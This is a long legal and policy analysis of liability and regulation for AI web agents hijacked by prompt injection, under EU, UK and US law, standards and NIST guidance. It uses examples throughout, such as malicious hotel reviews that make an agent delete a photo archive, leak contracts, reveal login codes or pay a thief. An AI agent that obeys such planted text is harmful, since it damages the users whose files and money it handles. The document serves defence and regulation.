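A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which researchers have documented for years, because it does not cover known defects, even those that nobody can fix. A company might try it for a new kind of attack, but the claimant could answer that the open route to the user's files was always discoverable. Some countries may restrict or exclude the defence.

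### Responsibility after the sale

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. For software, that defence fails if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update, an online service or a missing security update. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this longer responsibility as one of the directive's key innovations. The rule suits agents well because their models can change after sale. If a model supplier's new version follows instructions in malicious reviews more often, the agent's manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the browser was safe when it shipped.

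Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it is able to supply updates. Ending support under the Cyber Resilience Act might therefore not end liability under the directive, because a company that has stopped patching an agent may still be able to patch it. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but it makes the manufacturer liable for damage if a necessary one is missing. This liability ends ten years after the product reached the market or was last substantially modified, or later for injuries that are slow to appear. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

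### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A traveller can't do that without the agent's records, which the manufacturer usually holds. Once the traveller has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. That could include the session log and the results of attack tests. The manufacturer may also have to compile a new document from its records.

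These disclosure rules cover only companies in the lawsuit, so a traveller who wants the model supplier's records has a reason to sue both companies.

The directive then helps the claimant with several presumptions, all of which the manufacturer may rebut:

| What the court presumes | When | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The product is defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required | It withholds the session log |
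| The product is defective | It breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | From December 2027, it lacks access controls that the CRA requires |
| The product is defective | It malfunctions obviously in ordinary use | It deletes files when asked to compare prices |
| The defect caused the damage | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | An agent with no limit on deletion has deleted files |
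| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely | Nobody can explain why the model followed the review |

A claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the model works. The recitals also apply the presumption to products that lack legally required logging, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

Freshfields notes that ENISA wants companies to record each decision to fix, mitigate, accept or postpone a vulnerability, with a named owner and a review date, and suggests that consistent records can support a later defence. Such records should help the manufacturer against a fine or a negligence claim. Under the directive, however, taking care is not a defence, and a court could order the manufacturer to disclose a record showing that it knew about the route to the user's files and accepted the risk.

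### Three losses

Suppose that hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent in three different cases:

| Loss | Product Liability Directive | Other routes | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer's photo archive is deleted | Covers it, if the photos were private and the loss cost money | Consumer contract law | The manufacturer pays for recovery, and the consumer may bear the sentimental loss |
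| A consumer's money goes to a thief | Doesn't cover it | Payment law, contract and national liability law | The bank if the payment was unauthorised, otherwise usually the consumer |
| A company's contracts leak | Doesn't cover it | Contract, negligence and trade secret law, with data protection law for people named in the contracts | The company |

A traveller connects the agent to a cloud drive that holds their photo archive, so that it can save its hotel comparison there. A review contains an instruction to empty the drive, and the agent follows it. The traveller sues the company whose name is on the agent and shows the court the original request and the empty drive. Deleting an archive during a hotel comparison looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The company could try to rebut that presumption with good test results, but it would have to explain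 why the software allowed deletion at all.

Blaming the stranger would not help the manufacturer. Under Article 13, courts cannot reduce liability just because a third party also contributed to the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The rule applies only if the product was defective, so the traveller can't win just by proving that an attack took place.

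A court may reduce the compensation if the traveller was also at fault, for example by failing to install an update. If the traveller had turned on automatic approval, the manufacturer would argue that this was negligent. But many users do it to avoid constant prompts, and under the recitals, normal use includes foreseeable lapses of concentration. The manufacturer's argument would be stronger if the product had clearly separated harmless approvals from permission to delete everything.

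The compensation could still be small. The traveller can claim the cost of recovering the photos, but there is no material loss if a free backup exists. Compensation for the distress of losing family pictures depends on national law. If the traveller also used the photos for work, even occasionally, the directive doesn't cover their loss.

The directive covers injury, damage to property and destruction of private data, but a transfer of money to a thief is none of these. Under Recital 24, purely economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French trade publication's analysis of the directive for companies that sell agents, gives the same interpretation.

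The traveller therefore has to look to payment law. Under the EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, apart from a possible €50, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. For most online payments it must also make the customer confirm the amount and the recipient. The result depends on how the money left the account:

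- The stranger uses a stolen login code to enter the traveller's account and makes the transfer. The traveller authorised nothing and should normally get a refund.
- The agent prepares a payment to the thief, and the traveller confirms it in the bank's app, believing that the recipient is the hotel. The bank will probably treat the payment as authorised, leaving the traveller with the loss.
- The agent pays the thief from a card that the traveller saved for hotel bookings, and the bank asks for no confirmation. The traveller can argue that consent to pay a hotel is not consent to pay a stranger. If a court agrees, the bank can't rely on the traveller's carelessness, because it didn't require strong authentication.

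A confirmation screen can stop the theft, but a traveller who misreads it may lose the right to a refund. The traveller could still sue the manufacturer under national law, usually by proving fault or a breach of contract, though few people would do so over a few hundred euros.

If an employee asks an agent to compare suppliers and a malicious page makes the agent upload a folder of contracts to a public site, the company cannot claim under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive treats leaked data differently from destroyed data. The company must instead rely on its contract with the agent's manufacturer or prove negligence.

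The company may also have to pay others. Its business partners could sue for breach of confidentiality. If the contracts contain personal data, the people named in them can claim compensation under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, including for distress. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the organisation has to prove its security measures were appropriate, although a breach alone doesn't prove they were inadequate. A company that gave a web-reading agent every contract it had would struggle to prove its measures were appropriate.

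### What deployers must do themselves

The GDPR puts the main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor is a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) in February 2026, states that an organisation that uses an agent in its work normally remains the controller, and that a company that provides the agent as a service is normally its processor.

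An employer whose agent books staff travel would therefore have to map where the travellers' data goes, identify every outside service the agent contacts and establish each one's legal role. It would also have to check its contracts with those services and carry out a new risk assessment, because adding an agent changes how the employer processes the data. Where the effect on people is serious, the AEPD also wants evidence beyond paperwork, such as the controller's own tests and a review of incidents other organisations have reported. It warns against letting an agent consent to new uses of data without some control. It also lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as a threat, so an employer can't meet its duties by telling staff to watch the agent.

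The guidance excludes household use, so the traveller on a private holiday doesn't have to map any data flows. The exclusion doesn't cover the companies that process the traveller's data.

The Dutch authority took a more restrictive line towards one kind of agent. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* reports that on 12 February 2026 it warned against using OpenClaw and similar systems because of the risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access. OpenClaw is an open-source agent to which users give full access to their computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, an opinion piece, mentions a misconfigured database that reportedly exposed about 1.5 million login tokens. This was an ordinary security failure, not prompt injection, but it shows how much an agent's credentials can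 reveal.

The two positions are compatible, because the Spanish authority explains how to use agents lawfully in general, while the Dutch authority advises against a group of experimental products. Neither bans agents. But an employer that installed OpenClaw after the Dutch warning and then suffered a leak would struggle to prove that its security was appropriate.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures suited to the risk. Mishcon de Reya points out that NIS2 adds duties for organisations that provide essential or important services, and that DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, adds duties for banks and other financial firms. Under NIS2, management must approve the security measures, which must cover suppliers and access control, and organisations must give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. A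 hospital could have to report a hijacked agent under NIS2 while the agent's manufacturer reports the same attack under the CRA.

NIS2 does not itself give victims a right to compensation. A patient whose records leaked from the hospital would normally claim under the GDPR.

### How far terms of service hold

Software companies commonly supply a product "as is", make users responsible for what they do with it, and cap their own liability in their terms. Under such terms, an agent's user could be responsible for choosing which accounts to connect and for checking what the agent does.

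These clauses have limited effect against a consumer in the EU. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive prevents a manufacturer from excluding or limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, so the terms could not defeat the claim for the deleted photos. The clauses may matter more for stolen money. EU law on unfair terms invalidates some of them, and the law on digital content requires consumer software to have the security that people can reasonably expect. The usual remedies are a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract, and a refund of a €20 subscription would cover little of a €900 loss. National law decides on damages.

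Companies have less protection when they contract with each other. A business that accepts a liability cap of one year's fees will often be bound by it, although national law may set aside clauses that cover deliberate or grossly negligent acts. If a small agent maker compensates a traveller and then tries to recover the money from the model supplier, the supplier's standard terms may block or limit the claim, because Article 15 protects only the injured person.

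The directive expressly allows one such arrangement, in which a manufacturer agrees not to seek repayment from a small software supplier whose component it uses. It provides no matching protection for a small manufacturer that buys from a large supplier.

Users are bound by their banks' terms as well. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that large US banks have found agents in customers' accounts, in many cases because customers shared their username and password, which the banks' terms forbid. A customer who follows the agent maker's setup instructions can therefore break the bank's rules.

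### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of the revised directive. State law mostly governs liability there, and a victim would usually begin with a negligence claim, which requires proof that the manufacturer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A foreseeable crime by an attacker doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer, and years of published attacks make prompt injection easy to foresee. But a manufacturer that tested thoroughly and limited the agent's permissions has a better defence than it would have in the EU.

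Product liability is less certain. The American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law defines a product mainly as tangible property, but allows courts to include other things that people buy and use in a similar way. Courts have split over whether software counts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case and concerned a death, so it gives limited guidance on a hijacked AI browser.

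Under the restatement, someone who alleges a defective design must normally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. In a case about an agent, the claimant could point to another browser that blocks email during a hotel search, and the manufacturer could answer that the block would make the product much less useful.

Many states also bar negligence and product liability claims for purely financial loss. Someone who lost only money to a hijacked agent may therefore have the same difficulty in California as in Spain.

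Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, promises to reimburse customers for unauthorised online transfers that they report promptly. American Banker's *Chase launches new anti-scam program* reports that banks typically reimburse unauthorised fraud but not payments that a scammer tricks the customer into making. A payment made by a hijacked agent fits neither category well, because the scammer has manipulated the software and the customer may not know about the payment.

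Federal law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers. The protection generally doesn't apply if the consumer gave their access details to the person who made the transfer and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. If a thief tricks an AI agent into making a payment, the bank could argue that the agent's maker made the transfer, using details the customer had given it. The customer could answer that the thief initiated the transfer and never received the password from anyone. The customer's argument seems fairer, since nobody authorised the payment, but the legislators who wrote the exception were thinking of people who lend their card to a relative.

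JPMorgan warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who entrust their credentials to an agent will bear the losses, according to ActuIA. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, reports that the bank also blocks outside agents that log in with customers' credentials, but still supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved services. Hong contrasts this with the German bank Scalable Capital, which lets AI models propose trades but requires the user to approve them and doesn't let the models make payments or withdraw money. That design avoids much of the dispute over who bears losses because a hijacked agent cannot send money to a thief.

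An agent's purchases also raise questions of contract law. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for another, and US courts generally treat software as a tool of whoever uses it. Federal and state laws on electronic transactions allow software to form a contract without human review if the software's action is attributable to the person the contract binds. If a malicious review makes the agent book a non-refundable suite, a hotel that knew nothing about the review can argue that the booking binds the traveller. This case is difficult because either the hotel or the traveller has to bear a loss that neither caused. If the hotel planted the review, the traveller could cancel the contract for fraud. TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports that JPMorgan's head of merchant services was unsure who would have to fix an agent's mistaken purchase.

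In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in what is now the best-known US lawsuit over a web agent. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's agent, Comet, entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for users who have given permission. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, and Perplexity appealed. The case could decide whether a website can refuse an agent that a customer has authorized, but it will not decide who is liable when a third party's text hijacks that agent.

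### Should manufacturers bear most of the responsibility?

The main argument for holding manufacturers responsible is that they control the design and can change it for every user at once. A traveller can't inspect the software and usually can't find the attacker.

Manufacturers can also spread the cost. Suppose one malicious review hijacks 100 of the 100,000 agents that read it, and each victim loses €500. That is a serious loss for each victim, but the €50,000 total comes to only 50 cents per user if the manufacturer includes it in the price or buys insurance.

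Manufacturers that had to pay for every hijack might remove useful functions, and small companies might leave the market while large ones absorbed the cost. Users might take less care. The directive partly addresses these problems by holding manufacturers liable only for defective products and by letting courts consider the victim's own fault. But a small manufacturer still risks a large claim over a weakness that nobody can fully remove.

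Some argue that deployers should share responsibility because they choose the agent's permissions. An employer that connects an agent to its whole contract archive creates a risk the manufacturer may not know about. This argument is persuasive when the deployer is a company with its own security staff, especially if it overrode a safer default. It is weaker for consumers, who in Yan's experiment often approved actions they had not requested. The manufacturer also decides which permissions a customer can combine, and could refuse to let an agent read strangers' pages while it has access to the archive.

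Only the supplier of a closed model can retrain it to resist malicious text. But the supplier may not know which tools each customer will connect, and a mistake that is harmless in a chat window can lose money when the agent has access to a bank account. That is a good reason for the agent's maker to answer first, but a supplier should still be held responsible if it exaggerated its model's resistance or weakened that resistance with an unannounced update.

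Victims shouldn't have to settle this argument before being paid. If both companies are liable under the directive, the traveller can claim the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide it between themselves. This is the directive's best feature for cases involving agents, but it applies only to losses the directive covers.

An AI liability directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025 might have helped with the others. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in national fault-based claims, including claims by companies and claims for financial loss. It would not have made manufacturers liable without fault.

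Its withdrawal is still disputed. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in an October debate for new liability rules, which the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it gives a traveller no right to recover stolen money. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that supply, build and use an AI system.

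## How existing regimes could be adapted

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not specify how to test an AI agent, what obligations a model supplier has to the companies that use its model, or whether an agent must be assessed again when attacks improve. British and American guidance addresses some of these questions, but it is not binding on manufacturers.

### The UK code and the standard built on it

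The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, so even its requirements, marked "shall" where recommendations are marked "should", apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from design to end of life, and it lists prompt injection through outside content among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, published by the UK's science and technology ministry (DSIT), reports that 80% of 123 respondents supported the plan.

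The government wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and the full European Standard, EN 304 223, in December, under the title *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. EN 304 223 isn't one of the standards ETSI is writing for the CRA, so following it gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity.

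The standard divides most duties between "developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", who embed, deploy or maintain one. The hotel agent's manufacturer would probably be both, and its model supplier would be a developer. These provisions matter most for an agent that reads untrusted content:

| Phase | Provision | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Both shall limit the system's permissions on other systems to what its function requires | The mailbox stays closed during a price comparison |
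| Design | Developers shall tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators shall tell users | The traveller learns that a review can hijack the agent |
| Development | Both shall re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | The browser maker tests the purchased model itself |
| Development | Operators shall tell users before they update a model | The traveller hears about the new model in advance |
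| Deployment | Operators shall explain the system's limitations and possible failures | The instructions explain which tasks are risky |
| Maintenance | Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again | A new model goes through the attack tests before release |
| Maintenance | Operators shall log system and user actions | The log shows that the agent opened the mailbox |
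| End of life | Both shall securely delete data and configuration details | The manufacturer erases the agent's stored memory |

The limit on permissions is the most useful of these, but it has the same loophole as the CRA's data minimisation rule, because a company can define the agent's function very broadly.

Under another provision, a company that relies on human oversight to control a risk must design and verify technical measures that make the oversight work. For a confirmation prompt, that could mean testing whether people notice a bad request, as Yan did.

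The standard is much less specific about attacks. Its introduction mentions prompt injection, but its provision on threat modelling lists only data poisoning, which corrupts a model's training data, and two ways of extracting information about that data. It requires security testing without specifying how many attacks to try or what counts as a success. The logging provision covers actions but not the text the agent read beforehand, so a compliant log might not show that a review caused the theft.

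ETSI also lets operators weigh cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" when choosing controls. Under the Commission's guidance on the CRA, a manufacturer can't set acceptable risk that way. A company could therefore follow EN 304 223 carefully and still sell an agent that breaches the CRA.

### The UK's connected-product law

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 sets binding security requirements for consumer devices that connect to the internet or to a network, such as phones, smart speakers and cameras. Most laptops and desktop computers are exempt. The requirements took effect in April 2024.

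Manufacturers of these devices have three main duties. They may not ship every unit with the same default password, they have to publish a contact for reporting security flaws, and they have to state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum for that period.

The law doesn't cover an agentic browser that the traveller downloads, because it is software rather than a device. The duties do extend to an agent that comes preinstalled on a phone, but none of the three would stop it from opening the mailbox. The law also doesn't require risk assessment, attack testing or reporting of exploited flaws. A British traveller may still benefit from the CRA, since a company that sells the same browser in the EU is unlikely to maintain a less secure edition for the UK.

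### What NIST has asked for and published

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent 2026 gathering evidence on agents. In January it published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. NIST asked how to patch an agent, how to restrict where it acts, how to undo its unwanted actions, and what information model suppliers should give the companies that build on their models.

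*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a Technology Policy Institute summary (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), reports that more than 80 organisations and individuals had sent substantive replies to NIST's request for information by March. Respondents generally ranked prompt injection through outside content as the main threat. Their most common request was for NIST to add agent-specific supplements to its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents and that established security practices need adapting.

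NIST has published several documents since then. Those from the autumn use the term "super intelligence" for what it previously called artificial intelligence.

- In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. NSA and CISA are the US signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity agencies.
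- Also in October, NIST continued a series on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do, with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).
- In November, it released a draft classification of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on attacks on agents and is taking comments until 18 December.

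The October practices do little to help the hotel traveller. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. A hijacked agent follows an attacker's direction, so it falls outside the definition. Anthropic and Microsoft had told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The new definition solves that problem for agents that go wrong on their own, but not for hijacked ones.

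None of these documents binds a private company, and NIST can't fine anyone. But its general catalogue of security controls applies to federal agencies, and NIST is writing supplements that adapt the catalogue to AI. The outline it opened for comment in January 2026 was for predictive AI rather than web agents. If NIST publishes a supplement for agents, federal agencies could require their suppliers to follow it.

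Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST's guidance to become compulsory in practice. Courts may use it as the measure of reasonable care in negligence cases, and insurers and government buyers may write it into their conditions. This is plausible but would be slow, and guidance without a test or threshold wouldn't help a court much.

### A standard for agentic browsers

The most direct way to adapt the CRA would be to write a standard for browsers with AI agents, which ETSI's draft browser standard excludes. This suggestion is an inference from that exclusion, as there seems to be no public proposal for a separate standard.

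ETSI could keep the draft's tests for encryption, updates and script isolation, and add a part on the agent. For the hotel agent, the new part might include three tests:

1. The tester makes the software act as if the model had asked to open the mailbox, and checks that the software refuses.
2. An attacker who can adapt gets a fixed number of attempts in each of a fixed number of scenarios, against the product as sold.
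3. The tester hijacks the agent and checks that an investigator can find the responsible review in the log.

If the standard covered all the relevant requirements and the Commission cited it, the ten-person company that sells an agentic browser could assess its own product. This would save the company money but remove the outside assessor, so a weak standard could leave travellers worse off than no standard.

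A browser standard could be out of date before anyone uses it, and critics of early standards can point to the AI Act's standards as an example. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that two of the main classifications of attacks on agents appeared too late for the drafting of the Act's cybersecurity standard, and that the working documents did not yet reflect them. It also cites a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the Act's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

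ETSI could reduce this problem by specifying results instead of designs. For example, it could require that no text on a hotel page can make the agent send mailbox data to another site without the user's approval. Manufacturers could meet that rule with separate sessions, data labels or a method developed later. The attack tests would go out of date faster, so ETSI would have to revise them often. The Commission would then have to cite each new version before it carried a presumption of conformity.

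### Permission limits outside the model

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all told NIST that an agent needs at least one layer of fixed enforcement outside the model. Perplexity makes Comet, so it was recommending a restriction on its own kind of product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly argues that, for high-risk systems, a standard for Article 15 of the AI Act has to deal with an agent's privileges in the system's architecture.

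A legal duty for all web agents would go further than either. It might require the product to restrict sites, tools and data in every task, using controls that neither the model nor anything it reads can change. In the hotel example, the software would allow access to booking sites but not the mailbox, so the model couldn't get the login code even if it followed the instructions in the review. Experiments on existing defences support such limits, but also show that restricting access can't stop web content from distorting the ranking of hotels.

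Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that a standard that fixes one architecture favours firms whose products already match it, and a mandated layer could have this effect. In its filing to NIST, Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, recommended isolating agents in virtual machines rather than in containers, a lighter method in which programs share the core of the operating system. Okta and GoDaddy each used their filings to promote a way of giving agents their own identities. Any of these designs might be good, but if the law required one of them, a company that had built something else would have to start again.

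The duty can avoid this by stating the required property and leaving the method open, as the sentence about what the model can't change does. It would be harder to stop a manufacturer from setting limits so wide that they never block anything. A regulator could address the worst cases with a short list of actions that an agent may never take based on what it has read, such as sending a login code to another site. For everything else, an assessor would still have to judge what the task needs.

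At present, the mail provider can't tell the agent from the traveller. Requiring agents to identify themselves separately would add a second check. The provider could then let the agent read ordinary messages but withhold login codes, even if the browser's manufacturer hadn't restricted the agent's access to the mailbox.

### A published success rate or a legal ceiling

A law could require manufacturers to publish their agents' attack success rates, or ban agents whose rates are too high. Nobody appears to have proposed a legal limit on the success rate of prompt injection, so this option is also an inference. Some filings to NIST come close to proposing one. Google asked for agent-specific benchmarks, and researchers at Princeton proposed protocols for measuring reliability, arguing that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time.

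The Princeton figures concern reliability in general, but they show how demanding a ceiling on the hijack rate could be. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need about 300,000 independent hijack attempts, all of which fail.

If publication were compulsory, an employer could compare AI travel agents before buying one for its staff. A ceiling of, say, 10% would keep the worst products off the market, so the employer wouldn't have to compare them.

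The rate depends on the attacker as much as on the agent. In Anthropic's coding test, Claude Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards would have met a 10% ceiling against the earlier attacker and exceeded it against the stronger one. Under a single ceiling, a change in the hotel ranking would also count the same as a stolen login code.

A regulator could have the same outside tester attack every product and report results separately for each kind of harm. This would make published attack success rates useful and show buyers which companies are improving. It wouldn't justify any particular ceiling on those rates, because nobody knows what rate in a laboratory corresponds to an acceptable number of victims on the web. A ceiling would also need revision every time the attacker improved, so a legal product could become illegal within months.

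Publishing test results could also help attackers. NIST asked respondents which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became compulsory or public. An attacker would learn little from the attack success rate and the test conditions, but could reuse the wordings that worked. Manufacturers could give those wordings to the assessor and leave them out of the public report.

### Continuous assessment

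*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) makes the fullest argument for changing when assessment happens. The paper concerns AI that finds and exploits flaws in other products, such as cameras and robots. It expressly sets aside whether prompt injection fits the CRA, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to web agents.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that following the CRA's process shows that a product is reasonably secure only if four things are true of the world, and that AI attackers threaten all four:

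| Premise | How AI attackers threaten it | Does the problem carry over to prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws takes scarce human skill | AI tools can search for flaws cheaply and in parallel | Yes. Automated attackers already write injections, and a person needs little skill to try one |
| A manufacturer can list a product's known exploitable flaws at release | An attacker can uncover a hidden flaw a week later, though the product hasn't changed | Partly. A manufacturer can list routes, such as from a review to the mailbox, but not every wording that works |
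| Attacks are rare events that someone can detect | Automated probing becomes constant, or leaves fainter traces | Partly, for another reason. Injections by strangers seem rare, but a hijacked agent's actions look like the user's |
| Fixes keep pace with the discovery of flaws | Attackers can exploit a flaw before users receive the update | Yes for the browser's ordinary code. For the model, no update removes the weakness completely |

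Mayoral-Vilches thinks the CRA can still work if the first premise no longer holds, because manufacturers can deal with the most dangerous flaws first and document their reasons. Losing the other three is more serious, because a manufacturer could then follow every step correctly and still hold a certificate that no longer describes the product's security.

The evidence is strongest for the fourth premise. Mayoral-Vilches cites data on 3,549 publicly catalogued flaws for which someone had written an exploit. The median time between disclosure and exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and to zero in 2025. The data show why an agentic browser that runs weeks behind on Chromium's security fixes is dangerous, whatever its model does with a malicious review. The sample leaves out flaws without exploits, so it doesn't show that every flaw is this urgent.

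For the second premise, the paper cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. AI systems in the competition found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones, at about $152 per task. The claim that attacks will become too constant to report is more of a forecast, and Mayoral-Vilches treats it as one that events up to 2028 could disprove.

The paper proposes three changes to the law:

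- Some form of monitoring or periodic reassessment would supplement the single assessment before sale.
- Assessors would judge "known exploitable vulnerabilities" against a regularly updated description of what attackers can do.
- A major advance in attack methods could trigger a new assessment, even if the manufacturer had changed nothing.

The third change would matter most for the hotel agent. Suppose a researcher publishes a style of review that hijacks most agents. The browser has not changed, so no substantial modification has occurred and no new conformity assessment is due. Under the proposal, publication alone would reopen the assessment.

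Mayoral-Vilches somewhat overstates how static the CRA is. The manufacturer's own duties continue throughout the support period, and companies that choose full quality assurance face periodic audits. The gap for web agents is that third parties may have no duty to reassess the product when attackers improve.

NIST (2026) also favours moving to continuous monitoring and updating for AI security. In June it announced that a mathematical proof supports the change. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. Such a proof can explain why one round of testing isn't enough, but it can't determine how often to repeat the tests or who should pay for them.

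Cost is the most serious objection. A small company might never know whether its product still complied, and it would need staff or software to keep checking. Mayoral-Vilches wants AI defenders to do much of this work under human supervision, but acknowledges that a defender gives attackers another target. This risk is especially important for web agents, because a defender that reads malicious reviews can be hijacked too.

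Mayoral-Vilches replies that defence can be affordable. In the paper's tests, an AI defender that a small manufacturer could run on its own equipment reduced the attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. These results need some caution because Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a security company whose own AI tools supplied much of the evidence for the remedy. The tests also involved attacks on robots' software, not text that misleads a model.

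A more modest version would suit the hotel agent better. The manufacturer could rerun automated attacks every three months and whenever a major new attack technique appears, and an assessor could check a sample of the results. OpenAI's hardening loop for Atlas shows that a large company can already do the manufacturer's part. A small company would probably need a shared testing service, and nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

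### Duties for model suppliers

A browser maker can't reassess its agent if it doesn't know that the model has changed. ETSI EN 304 223 partly addresses this by recommending that developers help operators evaluate model changes, for example through preview access and versioned interfaces, which let a customer keep using a particular version. The UK code makes the same recommendation. Both use "should", so a supplier can follow either document and still replace its model without giving operators a chance to evaluate the new one.

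The amended AI Act contains a stronger rule, the written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier, but an ordinary hotel agent isn't high-risk. There seems to be no proposal to extend binding duties of this kind to suppliers for all web agents, so the following version is again an inference. A supplier might have to:

- announce a model change a fixed time in advance, such as 60 days
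- keep the old version available during that time
- share its injection test results for the new version, including the test conditions
- warn every affected customer when it learns of an attack that works through its model.

The hotel agent's manufacturer could use the 60 days to run the same attacks on the old and new models. If the new model followed malicious reviews more often, the manufacturer could tighten the agent's permissions before any traveller used it. The duty to warn customers would also help when the same attack wording works on ten companies' agents, because the supplier would have to warn all ten.

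Requiring advance notice of updates could make users less safe if it delayed urgent repairs. The rule would need an exception for security fixes, requiring suppliers to give notice the same day and keep the old version available for comparison. Suppliers might label ordinary updates as urgent to use the exception, but they would at least have to give a written reason.

None of these duties requires a supplier to know what each customer has connected to the model. They concern information that only the supplier has, and the browser maker remains responsible for deciding whether its agent can open a mailbox. Companies that run their own copy of an open-weight model need less of this protection because they decide when to change it. The developer of a free model may also have no list of users to warn.

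A legal duty would help a small manufacturer mainly because it doesn't depend on bargaining. A large browser company can probably negotiate for notice already, but a ten-person company usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms.

### The case for waiting

Research on prompt injection is young, and there are good reasons to let it mature before writing its methods into law, because a standard can preserve a mistake. If a regulator had required SOPGuard's approach as soon as it stopped every attack in its first test, manufacturers would now be building a defence that ignores leaks within a single site. Zverev and colleagues exposed that weakness because researchers were still free to disagree about where the boundary should be.

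Early rules also burden small companies more. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST that guidance written for companies with vast computing resources could shut small developers out. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that ACT was the only filer to raise this directly. They think the danger of one company capturing the rules is low for now, because many kinds of company build parts of agents and none dominates. They worry more about the standards process, since everyone else must build to whichever design wins.

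Open-source developers are in an even harder position, because a volunteer project can publish good code and fix flaws quickly but may have nobody to commission adaptive attacks or write a conformity file. A company that sells a product based on that code can do this work. Companies that find the work too expensive may instead choose a closed product whose supplier provides the documents, whether or not it is safer.

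A manufacturer could also meet several of the provisions in EN 304 223 without securing its agent, by producing a policy, an audit trail and a rerun of last year's attack tests. An assessor with little experience of agents may find it easier to check that these documents exist than to judge whether text in a stranger's review can make the agent act on the user's mailbox.

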